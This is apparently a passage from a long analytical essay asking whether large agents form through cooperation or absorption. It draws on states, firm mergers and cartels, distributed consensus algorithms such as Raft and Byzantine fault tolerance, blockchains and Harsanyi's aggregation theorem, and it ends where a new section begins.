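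But Qin was itself a group of people, and its king could not have conquered anyone alone. He depended on large armies of soldiers who could have deserted, and Qin kept them obedient with harsh punishments and by giving land and rank to those who killed enemies. No human ruler has ever become powerful without the work of other people. The conquest of China is therefore good evidence that a state can absorb its rivals without first cooperating with them for long, but it is not evidence that a single agent could do so alone.

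### Unions that stopped or came apart

The European Union has been something between an alliance and a state for decades. In 1952 its six founding governments signed a treaty to create a common army, but the French parliament rejected it two years later. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed constitution in 2005. The Union's courts can overrule national laws in many fields and fine governments that disobey, but the Union has no army or general power to tax, and it relies on national officials to carry out most of its decisions. Members can leave, as Britain did in 2020. By the definition used here, the Union is still in a cooperative phase, and it need not end in a merger or a break-up.

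Riker's theory offers one explanation. American protection let western Europe meet the Soviet threat without a common government. But the members also have different languages, parties and welfare systems, and they might have refused to merge even under a greater threat.

Yugoslavia, by contrast, broke up. After 1945 it was a federation of six republics under a communist government that could enforce its decisions. The constitution of 1974 gave the republics much more power, and after the death of the country's leader, Tito, in 1980, the republics and two provinces took turns heading a collective presidency. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in 1991. Slovenia's war lasted ten days, but the war that began in Bosnia the following year killed about 100,000 people. By 1991 the Soviet threat that had helped to hold the federation together had faded, so the breakup fits Riker's account.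 But the ruling party's authority had also faded, and the country was in a severe economic crisis. It is hard to say which of these mattered most.

Absorption can also fail. Soon after the First Emperor died in 210 BCE, rebels revived several of the kingdoms Qin had conquered, and the Qin dynasty collapsed within a few years. The Han dynasty then reunited the country by force. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* describes many societies that shrank because they never developed institutions able to control a larger area, though growth has been more common than decline. A state that has absorbed or merged with others may still contain parts that could become independent agents again.

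### How far a state is one agent

States at least roughly meet List and Pettit's conditions for group agents, but a group agent need not be a unitary agent in everything it does. In October 1962, President Kennedy was trying to avoid provoking the Soviet Union while he negotiated over its missiles in Cuba. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, an American spy plane on a routine mission strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. An observer who explained every American action by one set of goals would have taken the flight for a threat, and would have predicted American behaviour that day less well than one who knew that the air force followed its own schedules. For most of the crisis, though, explaining American actions by one set of goals worked well, because Kennedy's orders decided where the ships went and whether anyone would invade.

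A state can also be more unified for one purpose than for another. After 1871, Bavaria was part of a single agent in war, when its troops served under the German emperor, but it still ran its own trains. In 1850, the United States had one foreign policy, but its states were deeply divided over slavery.

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, asks whether human society is undergoing an evolutionary transition in individuality, like the one that joined cells into animals. Carmel looks at society's size, its specialisation and the extent to which people can live outside it. The largest political units have grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion, and hardly anyone has been able to live outside a society since the first cities of Mesopotamia. These are good measures of dependence, but people can depend on a society without sharing a common purpose. West and colleagues deny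 that human societies are individuals, partly because so much conflict remains within them. Unlike a liver cell, a person who could not survive alone can still vote against the government, evade its taxes or move to another country.

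## How firms form, grow and merge

Firms, like states, absorb their rivals and merge with them. But a firm can start with one person, and its employees can usually leave by giving notice. Firms therefore show how one agent can grow large mainly by making contracts with others.

### Directing work or buying it

A baker who needs deliveries can pay a courier for each trip or hire a driver. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why anyone hires the driver. Economists could already explain how prices coordinate people without anybody in charge. But inside a firm, a worker usually changes departments because a manager orders it, and it isn't obvious why firms need managers if prices work so well.

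Coase's answer is that using prices costs something. Buyers have to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract saves some of that work, but buyers can't specify months ahead exactly what they will want. An employment contract leaves the details open. For an agreed wage, the worker follows the employer's directions within certain limits, and the employer decides later what needs doing. (A contract without limits, Coase notes, would be voluntary slavery, and courts would not enforce it.)

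Directing people also has a cost, which rises as a firm grows because its managers have more to organise and make more mistakes. A firm should therefore grow until directing one more task costs as much as buying it from outside. Suppose that finding and contracting with a supplier costs 10 per task, while directing the *n*th task inside the firm costs 2 + 0.1*n*. The two costs are equal at the 80th task, so the firm should direct 80 tasks and buy the rest.

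People can do the same work with or without an employer. In the Lancashire cotton industry, for example, a weaver could work independently by renting power and workshop space and getting looms and yarn on credit.

### The hold-up problem

Contracts are riskier when one side has to invest first. Suppose a supplier can spend 60 on a machine whose output is worth 100 to one particular buyer and nothing to anyone else. They agree on a price of 80, which would leave each with a gain of 20. Once the supplier has bought the machine, the buyer finds a gap in the contract and reopens the price. If they split the 100 evenly, the supplier gets 50 and loses 10. A supplier who expects this won't buy the machine, and the two firms lose a possible combined gain of 40. A single owner of both businesses would buy the machine and keep the 40.

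Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's idea into a theory of transaction costs, emphasised how specialised the investment is. Before buying the machine, the supplier can choose among many customers, but afterwards it depends on one. A courier with an ordinary van doesn't have this problem, because the van can be used to serve other customers. Williamson therefore expected firms to own the businesses they trade with when investments are specialised and the future is hard to predict. A manager within a single firm can settle disputes by giving an order, whereas two separate firms might go to court.

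Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore added that people go on bargaining after a merger. No contract covers everything, and whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in the cases the contract leaves open. Ownership therefore strengthens the owner's bargaining position and weakens everyone else's. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) illustrates this with the manager of a franchise café, who can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes.

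Suppose that effort costs her 30 and raises the café's profit by 50 within the franchise, or by 40 if she runs the café alone. If she owns the café, she can count on 40 and would get half of the other 10. Her gain of 45 is more than the effort costs her, so she makes it. If the franchise owns the café, she can't count on any of the added profit. She would get half of the 50, which is less than the effort costs her, so she doesn't make it.

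A single owner solves the supplier's problem because an owner can buy a machine, but someone's willingness to learn is harder to buy. Under this theory, independent agents therefore have a reason to merge in some cases and to stay apart in others.

### Firms that began with one owner

Many firms start with one person who puts up money and hires others. Sam Walton opened the first Walmart store in 1962, and the company now employs about two million people. These employees have their own interests and can quit, so they are constituents of a kind. But the firm was already an agent when they joined, and they accepted a place in it instead of creating it together. Growth through contracted parts like these requires cooperation, but only after the agent exists. Firms with several founders are different, because the founders often work together for a while before there is a company.

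Such a firm can dominate an industry without taking over its rivals. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, describes how a few very large meatpackers rose in the late nineteenth century through innovations that made fresh meat cheaper and easier to get. Many small producers suffered, but the meatpackers did not need them as partners to make these innovations.

Like the king of Qin, the owner of a large company depends on other people's work. But an owner whose machines could do all that work would need only suppliers and customers, who don't become part of the firm.

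### From pools to trusts

Other large firms did form after a period of cooperation. In the late nineteenth century, American manufacturers often formed *pools*, cartels in which separate firms agreed to limit output or keep prices up. Any member could gain by secretly undercutting the others, and courts generally would not enforce the agreement. John D. Rockefeller, the president of Standard Oil, dismissed all such agreements as "ropes of sand". One pool, made up of oil refiners, collapsed in 1872.

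Standard Oil's share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s. As Lamoreaux explains, it owed much of this to the railroads' scheme to give a select group of refiners a discount on shipping and part of what their rivals paid to ship oil. Oil producers forced the railroads to abandon the plan, but for several months it looked likely to ruin any refiner left out. In that time Rockefeller persuaded the other refiners in Cleveland to sell to him, many at prices they thought too low. Firms outside a pool normally do well because they can undersell its members, but these refiners sold because the scheme would have let its members undersell them. Standard then merged secretly with refiners in other cities who had been part of the scheme. Standard therefore grew through a combination of agreed mergers and a good deal of absorption.

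Ohio law did not allow one corporation to own stock in another. Standard Oil's lawyers got round this with a *trust*, in which the shareholders of all the companies gave their stock to a single board of trustees to vote on their behalf. Makers of whisky, sugar and lead copied the idea. When the Ohio Supreme Court ordered Standard to leave the trust in 1892, its owners kept control and later reorganised it under New Jersey law as a holding company, a corporation that owns others. By 1892 one board had directed the companies for about ten years, so becoming a holding company changed little about who made the decisions.

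The great wave of mergers came between 1895 and 1904. By Lamoreaux's count, about 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations, averaging roughly eleven firms each. On a conservative estimate, a third of the combinations at first held more than 70% of their markets, and half held more than 40%. Counts vary with the sources, and *Factories of Ideas?* (Creanza, 2025) puts the number of firms at more than 2,600.

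Bittlingmayer (1984), in *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?*, reports that until 1902 about 90% of the firms that disappeared did so when several combined at once, rather than by selling out one at a time to a larger buyer. Wire and nail makers, a typical case, had a cartel called the Wire Nail Association in the mid-1890s. In 1898 fourteen mills merged into the American Steel and Wire Company, which by 1900 owned nearly every wire and nail plant in the country. U.S. Steel took it over in 1901.

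### Why cartels became single firms

In *The Great Merger Movement*, a summary of her 1985 book, Lamoreaux attributes the mergers to an unusual series of events. Industries with expensive new factories expanded quickly after 1887, and a deep depression began in 1893. A factory with high fixed costs may lose less by selling at low prices than by standing idle, so firms kept cutting prices, and ordinary collusion could not stop them. When share prices recovered at the end of the decade, manufacturers took the opportunity to merge.

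Bittlingmayer uses an example to show why fixed costs make competition unstable. Three strangers will each pay up to $7 for a ride to the airport. Two cabs arrive, each with two seats, and a trip costs the driver $6 however many passengers he takes. Using both cabs is best overall, since the rides are worth $21 and cost $12. But competing drivers undercut each other until the fare reaches $3. At that fare even a full cab only covers its cost, so one driver gives up. The other can then charge $7, which brings the first driver back, and the undercutting resumes. The drivers could end this cycle by agreeing on a fare or by merging. A cartel may therefore be a remedy for unstable competition as well as a way to overcharge.

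This doesn't explain why firms would merge when they could form a cartel. Suppose controlling prices is worth 100 a year to an industry, but its cartel breaks down half the time, so the cartel is worth 50 a year on average. A merged firm gets the full 100, minus the extra cost of running one large company. If that extra cost is above 50, the firms do better to keep the cartel. But if hostile courts make the cartel fail nine years out of ten, it is worth only 10 a year, and the firms do better to merge unless the extra cost is above 90.

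Court rulings in the 1890s shifted the balance from cartels toward mergers in the United States. In 1895 the Supreme Court upheld a merger of sugar refiners, and many lawyers concluded that mergers were legal. In 1897 it ruled that railroads could not fix prices together and made clear that the rule covered manufacturers too. In February 1898 an appeals court ruled against a cartel of six iron-pipe makers, and the trade journal *Iron Age* predicted that manufacturers would have to consolidate instead. Mergers absorbed 69 manufacturing and mining firms in 1897, 303 in 1898 and 1,208 in 1899.

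The timing fits the end of the depression equally well. From 1895 to 1899, the federal government brought only seven cases against agreements between competitors, although there were hundreds of cartels. Britain had a merger wave in the same years without a comparable law, but year-to-year changes in the two countries were only weakly correlated (0.38). The American mergers were worth 17 times as much in total, so the law may have enlarged a wave that would have happened anyway. Germany's highest court ruled in 1897 that cartel agreements were enforceable, and firms there went on to form hundreds of cartels.

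The law probably affected the form of these combinations more than it affected the firms' wish to combine. Many of the firms had cooperated for years without merging, and they might have continued if the courts had let them. Cooperation came before merger in these industries, but it didn't lead to merger by itself.

### How mergers turn out

The mergers often disappointed the people who arranged them. In *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904*, Lamoreaux concludes that most of the new combinations were less efficient than the rivals that soon appeared. The combinations' high prices attracted these rivals, and those that couldn't keep competitors out quickly lost their dominance. U.S. Steel kept them out for decades by controlling iron ore. For most of the others, having started as a group of cooperating firms gave no lasting advantage over competitors that hadn't.

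The mergers did well when measured by innovation. Creanza compared merged firms that already held patents with similar firms that had not merged. Patenting in the merged firms rose about fourfold, and breakthrough patents, those both original and influential, rose about sixfold. New research laboratories seem to explain much of the increase. Creanza estimates that the merger wave raised the total number of American breakthroughs by 13% between 1905 and 1940, raising it by 30% in fields close to science and lowering it by nearly 7% in other fields.

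The success rate of mergers depends on what counts as success and for whom. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?* notes that buyers pay premiums averaging well over 30% above a company's market price. If a buyer pays 130 for a company worth 100 and the merger creates savings worth 20, the buyer loses 10 even though the two companies are worth more together. High premiums show that buyers expect large gains, or perhaps that managers like to run bigger companies, but not that mergers produce those gains.

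Profitable mergers can also fail to happen. In late nineteenth-century New England, large merged banks earned much more than the small banks they replaced, yet Lamoreaux found that managers who would lose from mergers blocked them for years. Shareholders prevailed only after savings institutions had bought enough stock to outvote the managers. Whether a firm merges thus depends on who controls it, as well as on whether it would gain.

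### Why cheaper communication need not shrink firms

If firms exist because contracting is costly, cheap telephones and computers could make them either smaller or larger. Coase saw that inventions can have either effect, because most reduce the cost of directing work as well as the cost of buying it. The results below use the earlier example, in which buying a task costs 10 and directing the *n*th costs 2 + 0.1*n*.

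| What the invention does | Cost of buying a task | Cost of directing the *n*th task | Tasks done inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 + 0.1*n* | 80 |
| Halves the cost of buying | 5 | 2 + 0.1*n* | 30 |
| Halves the cost of directing | 10 | 1 + 0.05*n* | 180 |
| Halves both | 5 | 1 + 0.05*n* | 80 |

In American retailing, the savings in directing work seem to have been larger. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. They also cite research showing that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, more in sales than in staff.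 This may be because successful firms buy more technology, but the evidence hardly suggests that better communication breaks up large firms.

### Local knowledge and central control

The café example is one case of a more general model that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use to ask how AI might change who should own what. A headquarters and two local managers first agree on who will own each café. Each of the three then decides how much effort to invest, and they divide the proceeds. Each receives the average amount they would add to the proceeds if the three joined in a random order, a rule known as the *Shapley value*. The managers can work with headquarters, but not with each other unless headquarters is involved.

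Two numbers determine the managers' incentives. The first, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters controls both cafés instead of only hers. The second, α, is the fraction of that effort's value, when headquarters works with her café alone, that she could still get without headquarters. In a random order, a manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager one time in six. She joins before headquarters half the time, and then only her own café can help her. When she joins last, it makes no difference who owns the cafés. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to invest if

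λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Central ownership is better whenever coordination raises the return on a manager's effort enough, because headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns everything. If the manager could get a fifth of the value alone, coordination has to raise that return by more than 60%.

Hayek's point about local knowledge reverses the result. If a café is useless without knowledge that only its manager can have, headquarters gains nothing by owning it, and the manager loses her reason to learn. AI could weaken this argument by recording what managers know, as Walmart's sales data already record some of what shopkeepers once knew best. It could also let headquarters handle more cafés at once. In a version with 100 cafés and the same α of one fifth, raising the number that headquarters can process from 50 to 100 lowers the λ it needs from about 2.4 to about 1.2.

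Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to favour central control overall, but they list several things that could prevent this. Some situations are too rare to produce much data, distant sites may need to react before headquarters can answer, and laws may require a person to decide. AI could also make local control easier by giving local managers the knowledge held at headquarters.

The model can't show whether central control needs a cooperative phase, because it assumes that the parties agree on ownership at the start. Outside the model, a manager has little left to bargain with once the company has recorded what she knows. The company might then replace her without offering her a share.

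### Specialised minds

Coase's comparison can also apply to minds, which can work something out themselves or rely on others. People evolved without books, schools or markets, so each had to be able to do a little of everything. Even now they pass on skills slowly, through language. AI systems that could copy skills directly from one another, or join parts of themselves together, could rely on others much more easily, so each could get by with very few skills of its own.

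A growing store of solved problems would have a similar effect. If everything a civilisation has worked out were a ball, with new discoveries happening only at its surface, doubling the ball's radius would increase its volume eightfold but its surface only fourfold. The amount of new work would grow, but more slowly than the stock of available answers. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that most minds could look things up and leave original thinking to a few specialists.

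Narrow AI minds might then form a larger mind that could look after itself although none of its parts could, much as cells lost their self-sufficiency when they became parts of animals. The cooperative phase would end because the members had gradually lost the ability to leave, without any conquest or formal merger.

This argument rests on the assumption that one or a few agents haven't already absorbed all the others, so it can't show that powerful agents must begin as groups. Even in a world of many minds, some might value independence enough to accept losses to keep it. If every kind of mind has some weakness, others would gain by exploiting the most common kind, which could also keep the population diverse.

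A bigger difficulty is that minds could exchange everything easily and still want different things. Stock traders deal with one another in a fraction of a second, at very little cost, and still try to profit at one another's expense. Perfect communication would not have saved the supplier in the hold-up example either, because both sides knew exactly what the machine's output was worth and the buyer still gained by paying less for it.

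## How separate computers are made to act as one

Copies of a computer program have no desires, unlike stock traders, but they can still end up in different states because machines stop and messages arrive late. Engineers' methods for preventing this show the extra work it takes for many parts to act as one, even when they have no conflicting interests.

### Why copies disagree

Suppose a bank keeps an account on two computers, so that one can take over if the other stops. The balance is 100. A customer deposits 50 at about the same time as the bank adds 10% interest. Both computers do the arithmetic correctly, but the first receives the deposit first and ends with 165, while the second receives the interest first and ends with 160.

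Separate computers can act as one if each carries out the same *log*, a numbered list of commands, in order. Machines that start in the same state and run the same log end in the same state, provided that each command can have only one result. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) gives an example that breaks this condition. A file server records when someone last read a file, and if each copy of the server uses its own clock, the copies record different times. One machine therefore has to choose the time and send it to the others.

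A *consensus algorithm* keeps the logs identical while machines fail. Liskov and Brian Oki published one in 1988, and Leslie Lamport independently developed another, called Paxos, at about the same time. Paxos became the standard, but few people could follow it. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, report that they needed almost a year to understand it. They designed a simpler algorithm called Raft, and of 43 students who learned both, 33 answered questions about Raft better than questions about Paxos. Raft is now very widely used, according to *From Consensus to Chaos* (2026).

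### How Raft works with five servers

Raft divides time into numbered *terms*, each with at most one leader. Every server starts as a follower and waits a random time, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, for a message from a leader. The first server whose time runs out starts a new term, votes for itself and requests votes from the others. Each server votes only once per term, so at most one candidate can get three of the five votes. If the vote splits, the candidates wait another random time and try again.

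If A wins an election among five servers, A to E, it sends the others regular messages that keep them from starting another election. When a customer's deposit arrives, A adds it to its own log and copies it to the other four. The deposit is *committed* once three servers, including A, hold it. A then carries it out and replies to the customer without waiting for the slower servers.

Suppose A crashes after only B and C have received the deposit. The others stop hearing from A, and D's waiting time runs out first, so D becomes a candidate. But a server votes only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own, so D gets only two votes, its own and E's. B becomes a candidate next, wins, and copies the deposit to D and E. When A restarts, it detects that a later term has begun and becomes a follower.

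The deposit survives because any two majorities of five servers overlap. At least three servers hold it, and a new leader needs votes from at least three, so at least one voter has the deposit and will not vote for a candidate that lacks it. If A had crashed when only B had a copy, C could have won with the votes of D and E and then deleted the deposit from B's log. The customer would have had to send the deposit again, but A would never have confirmed it.

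Majority voting can give a group of judges inconsistent beliefs. Raft avoids this by using majority votes to choose a leader, whose log then overrides all the others, rather than to decide what the log should contain. List and Pettit proved that no group can have a certain four properties together, and the one Raft gives up is equal weight among members.

### How many faults a group can survive

A system needs 2*f* + 1 machines to survive *f* crashes, so five servers can survive two. It must be able to proceed without hearing from *f* machines, because they may have crashed. But the silent machines may only be slow, and *f* of those that replied may crash afterwards. So at least *f* + 1 machines must reply to ensure that at least one of them still has the command later. Together with the *f* silent machines, that makes 2*f* + 1.

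The problem is harder if faulty machines can send false or conflicting messages, perhaps because an attacker controls them. A faulty leader could send some servers a deposit as the next command and send others a withdrawal. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. If they can send only oral messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals.

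Computers on a network with unpredictable delays need 3*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* faulty ones, even if they sign their messages. The *f* faulty machines may never reply, so the system must be able to act on 2*f* + 1 replies. Any two sets of 2*f* + 1 machines share at least *f* + 1 machines, and at least one of those is honest and can block any decision that contradicts an earlier one. As Liskov puts it, "we can trust the group but not the individuals". With four machines and one liar, for example, any two sets of three share at least two machines, at least one of which is honest.

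The machines must also compare the messages they each received from the leader, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of machines. For a small group, the slowdown can be slight. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a file service that could tolerate machines sending false messages and ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one on a single machine.

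These limits set how many machines may fail, but they don't measure how likely it is that more will. Four servers running the same program may share a flaw, and one attack could then take over all four. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about Castro and Liskov's paper of the same name, considers writing the program several times independently, but warns that programmers tend to make similar mistakes.

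### What no algorithm can guarantee

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no algorithm can guarantee that machines will ever reach agreement if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive and even one machine may stop without warning. The other machines can't tell a stopped machine from a slow one. The proof shows that when machines must choose between two decisions, some starting states leave both possible, and an unlucky order of message deliveries can keep both possible forever.

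Agreement is still common in practice. Messages usually arrive within a predictable time, so engineers can treat a long silence as a failure. If the silence was only a delay, Raft may hold an unnecessary election, but it will not commit two conflicting commands. At worst, it could keep holding elections without choosing a leader, but the random waiting times make that unlikely.

If a network can split into parts that cannot communicate, no design can guarantee both that every request gets an answer and that every answer is the one a single machine would have given. This is the *CAP theorem* (for consistency, availability and partition tolerance), and Gilbert and Lynch give a short proof in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*. Suppose a broken cable cuts one server off from the rest, and a customer asks it for a balance that may have changed elsewhere. The server cannot find out whether the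 balance has changed, so it must either answer and risk being wrong or wait to answer until someone repairs the cable.

If two of Raft's five servers lose contact with the other three, those two cannot commit anything. Other systems let servers keep answering when they are cut off, and many allow this for some tasks but not others. An online shop might show a slightly outdated catalogue during a network failure but refuse to take payments. It would then act as one agent when handling money and as several when showing its catalogue, much as Bavaria went to war as part of Germany but ran its own trains.

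### What consistency costs

Even when nothing fails, keeping machines consistent takes time. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, expresses the capacity of *N* machines, as a multiple of what one machine can do, as

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1)).

The number *a* measures the delay from waiting for something that only one machine can use at a time. The number *b* measures the delay from keeping copies of data consistent. The term containing *b* grows with the square of *N*, because each machine may have to exchange updates with every other. Both numbers can be zero for jobs such as searching text, in which no machine needs to communicate with another, and a hundred machines then do a hundred times the work of one.

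With *a* = 0.03, capacity can never exceed 1/0.03, or about 33 times that of one machine, even if keeping the machines consistent adds no overhead. With *b* = 0.0005, the maximum is much lower.

| Machines | Capacity if consistency is free (*b* = 0) | Capacity with *b* = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| 44 | 19.2 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 25.2 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 28.7 | 7.4 |

Capacity peaks at √((1 − a)/b) machines, about 44 here. Beyond that, each new machine takes more work to coordinate than it contributes, and 200 machines do slightly less work than ten. Halving *b* raises the peak only to about 62 machines, with 16 times the capacity of one. Gunther compares the effect to Fred Brooks's rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later, and *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) applies the formula to groups of robots.

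The formula does not set a maximum size for agents in general. Engineers estimate *a* and *b* by measuring a particular system, and a better design can lower both. Gunther also derives the formula from a pessimistic case, in which all the machines request the shared resource at the same time.

Usually the most effective redesign reduces how much the machines have to agree on. Ten separate groups of 44 machines would do about 136 times the work of one machine, but nothing would keep data consistent across the groups. A few machines can also agree on behalf of many. Google's Chubby service uses a small group of servers to track names and which machine may change what, and much larger storage systems rely on it. Large systems can therefore act as one on some matters while most of their parts work independently.

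### Operating systems that hid the separate machines

In the 1980s, several research groups tried to make a network look like one computer. Users of Amoeba, developed in Amsterdam, logged in to the system as a whole, and Amoeba decided which processors would run their programs. The machines had no individual owners, according to HPI's lecture slides *The Amoeba Distributed Operating System* (2001). One Amoeba cluster had 80 processors.

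*The Sprite Network Operating System* (Ousterhout, Cherenson and colleagues, 1988) describes Sprite, a system developed at Berkeley that kept personal workstations but let running programs move between them. Sprite moved programs onto idle workstations and sent them back when someone returned to the machine. MOSIX, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, moved programs from busy machines to less busy ones.

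*Experiences with the Amoeba Distributed Operating System*, by Tanenbaum, van Renesse and colleagues, draws on more than eight years of development and use, and MOSIX lasted for decades. But no system of this kind became widely used, and it is hard to say which of several plausible reasons mattered most. Single computers kept getting faster. The developers of openMosix, a free offshoot of MOSIX, ended the project in 2008, saying that cheap multicore processors had made such clusters less important. Most people also wanted to run existing software, and small research teams had trouble keeping up with commercial operating systems.

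A more basic difficulty is that a network cannot be hidden completely. Fetching data from another machine takes far longer than from local memory, and the other machine can fail while the program keeps running. A program that ignores these differences may run very slowly or break. Ousterhout, who led the Sprite project, later helped design Raft, which does much less. It makes a few machines act as one in maintaining a log, and programmers decide how to use the log.

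### From separate stores to Spanner

Google built its large databases on this limited kind of agreement, and then extended it. Bigtable, introduced in the mid-2000s, spread tables over thousands of machines but guaranteed only that changes to a single row would happen completely or not at all. A program that moved money between two rows had to allow for only half the transfer going through. Google's advertising business split its customers among separate MySQL databases. As the business grew, engineers had to redistribute customers among more databases, and the last redistribution took over two years.

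Spanner, which Google described in 2012, replaced those separate databases. It divides data into many pieces and keeps several copies of each, often in different cities. A small group of servers running Paxos keeps the copies of each piece identical. If a change affects several pieces, all the groups involved must confirm that they can make it before any of them does.

Spanner also has to put changes made on different continents in a single order. It uses GPS receivers and atomic clocks, which give each machine the time and a limit on how wrong that time could be, usually a few milliseconds. Spanner gives each change a timestamp and does not reveal the result until that time has certainly passed everywhere. So a change that starts afterwards, anywhere in the world, gets a later timestamp.

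Outside designers created all of these systems. The move to Spanner brought many separate databases into one system, but not by agreement, since the databases had no interests and could not have refused. Raft's servers differ from the members of a small federation, though their elections may look similar. A server that ignores the majority is broken, whereas a canton that ignored the Swiss Diet had its own reasons.

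Distributed databases show that many parts can act as one without going through a cooperative phase. They are weaker evidence about powerful agents, because a database hardly has goals, and its designers had already decided what it was for. The limits on speed and agreement would still apply to a powerful agent that ran on many computers, however it began. If rivals could take over some of its machines, it would also need protection against false messages from those machines.

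### Networks and ledgers with many owners

The Internet's parts have owners with their own interests. Its designers wanted to connect existing networks that belonged to different organisations. They required a common format for messages and addresses, and left each owner in charge of its own network. In the late 1970s people used the Internet to send mail and files, and Liskov recalls that there was little understanding of how to run one application across many machines.

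The Internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, and each decides which others to exchange traffic with. In October 2005, Level 3, an American network company, stopped exchanging traffic directly with a rival, Cogent, in a dispute over the terms. For several days, some customers of each company could not reach customers of the other. The networks' owners cooperate because a network that connects to nothing is of little use, but after more than four decades they show no sign of becoming one agent. No single set of goals explains what the Internet carries, and the Internet has no procedure for making group decisions.

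Blockchains come closer to merging their members. A *blockchain* is a shared record, usually of who owns what, that many independent parties keep on their own machines. The parties must agree on the order of transactions, so they need a consensus algorithm. If they are a known group of firms, they can use Raft, one of the options covered in *SoK* (2021), a survey of such systems. But Raft assumes that faulty machines stop working rather than send false messages, which is risky to assume when the machines belong to competitors.

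Libra, a digital currency that Facebook announced in 2019, was to use an algorithm descended from Castro and Liskov's. Each company in an association would run the algorithm on its own machine. PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and several others withdrew within months, as regulators and politicians attacked the plan. The association sold its remaining assets in 2022 without having launched a currency. The algorithm could tolerate a minority of machines that sent false messages, but it still depended on the companies wanting to take part.

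Bitcoin relies on computing work rather than one vote per machine, because anyone can join and one person could otherwise vote many times. Machines compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions and receives new coins. Those coins are worth something only if the other participants accept the batch, so even a selfish owner usually does best by following the common rules. This form of conflict suppression works without a central authority as long as no group controls most of the computing work. In 2014 one group of cooperating owners briefly controlled about half of it, and some members left in response.

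Bitcoin's participants act as one in keeping the record and otherwise act independently. They can also leave and take a copy of the record, whereas a state leaving a federation could hardly take a copy of the federation's army. Participants in Ethereum, another blockchain, split in this way in 2016 after someone exploited a flaw in an investment fund's program to take about $50 million. Most agreed to alter the record to return the money, but a minority refused and kept the original. Both versions still exist, each with its own currency.

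## When independent agents would agree to merge

Ethereum's participants split into two groups after disagreeing about $50 million. According to one line of argument, agents that could negotiate freely and bind themselves to the result would instead go beyond cooperation and merge into one agent, because anything short of merging would leave some of them worse off than necessary.

### Gains that separate agents leave unclaimed

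An arrangement is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody could do better under another arrangement without someone else doing worse. All such arrangements form the *Pareto frontier*. Agents that settle for an arrangement off the frontier are passing up a change that would help at least one of them and hurt none. If bargaining takes no time or resources, they should continue until they reach the frontier.

A group on the frontier has to trade its members' interests against each other at a constant rate. Suppose Alice and Bob run a business together, and a number called *utility* measures how much each of them values a result. In one decision they give up 3 units of Alice's utility to gain 1 for Bob. In another they give up 3 units of Bob's to gain 1 for Alice. Reversing both decisions would make each of them 2 units better off. To rule out such mistakes, the business needs a fixed rate of exchange, which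 means acting as if it maximised a weighted sum of the two utilities:

U = w₁ × (Alice's utility) + w₂ × (Bob's utility).

A business that always maximised this sum would have one set of goals and count as a unitary agent. Alice and Bob could achieve this by agreeing on the weights and having a machine or manager use them to make every later decision.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi arrived at the same formula while studying how to judge the welfare of a whole society. The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applies to a group under these conditions:

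- each member's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms;
- the group's preferences satisfy them too;
- the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, and prefers an option that some members prefer and none opposes;
- everyone agrees on how probable each result is;
- the membership is fixed.

The expected-utility axioms require an agent to rank all its options consistently, including gambles. Under one of them, *independence*, an agent that prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a lottery ticket for tea to an otherwise identical ticket for coffee. An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it gave every result a number and chose the option with the highest average, weighted by probability.

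Under these conditions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but others have since proved the result in several ways. The theorem does not determine the weights. One version, described in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, also requires impartiality between members. Another approach, discussed in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), scales everyone's utility to the same range before adding. Either method may appeal to a moral philosopher, but an agent with more bargaining power, such as a stronger army, would probably demand a larger weight.

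The second condition assumes much of what we want to know, because a group whose preferences satisfy the axioms already chooses as a single agent would. The theorem therefore describes what a merged agent would want, but doesn't give independent agents a reason to merge. The argument from unclaimed gains gives them one, but only if they can bargain without spending time or resources and can rely on each other's promises.

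### Two people and ten cakes

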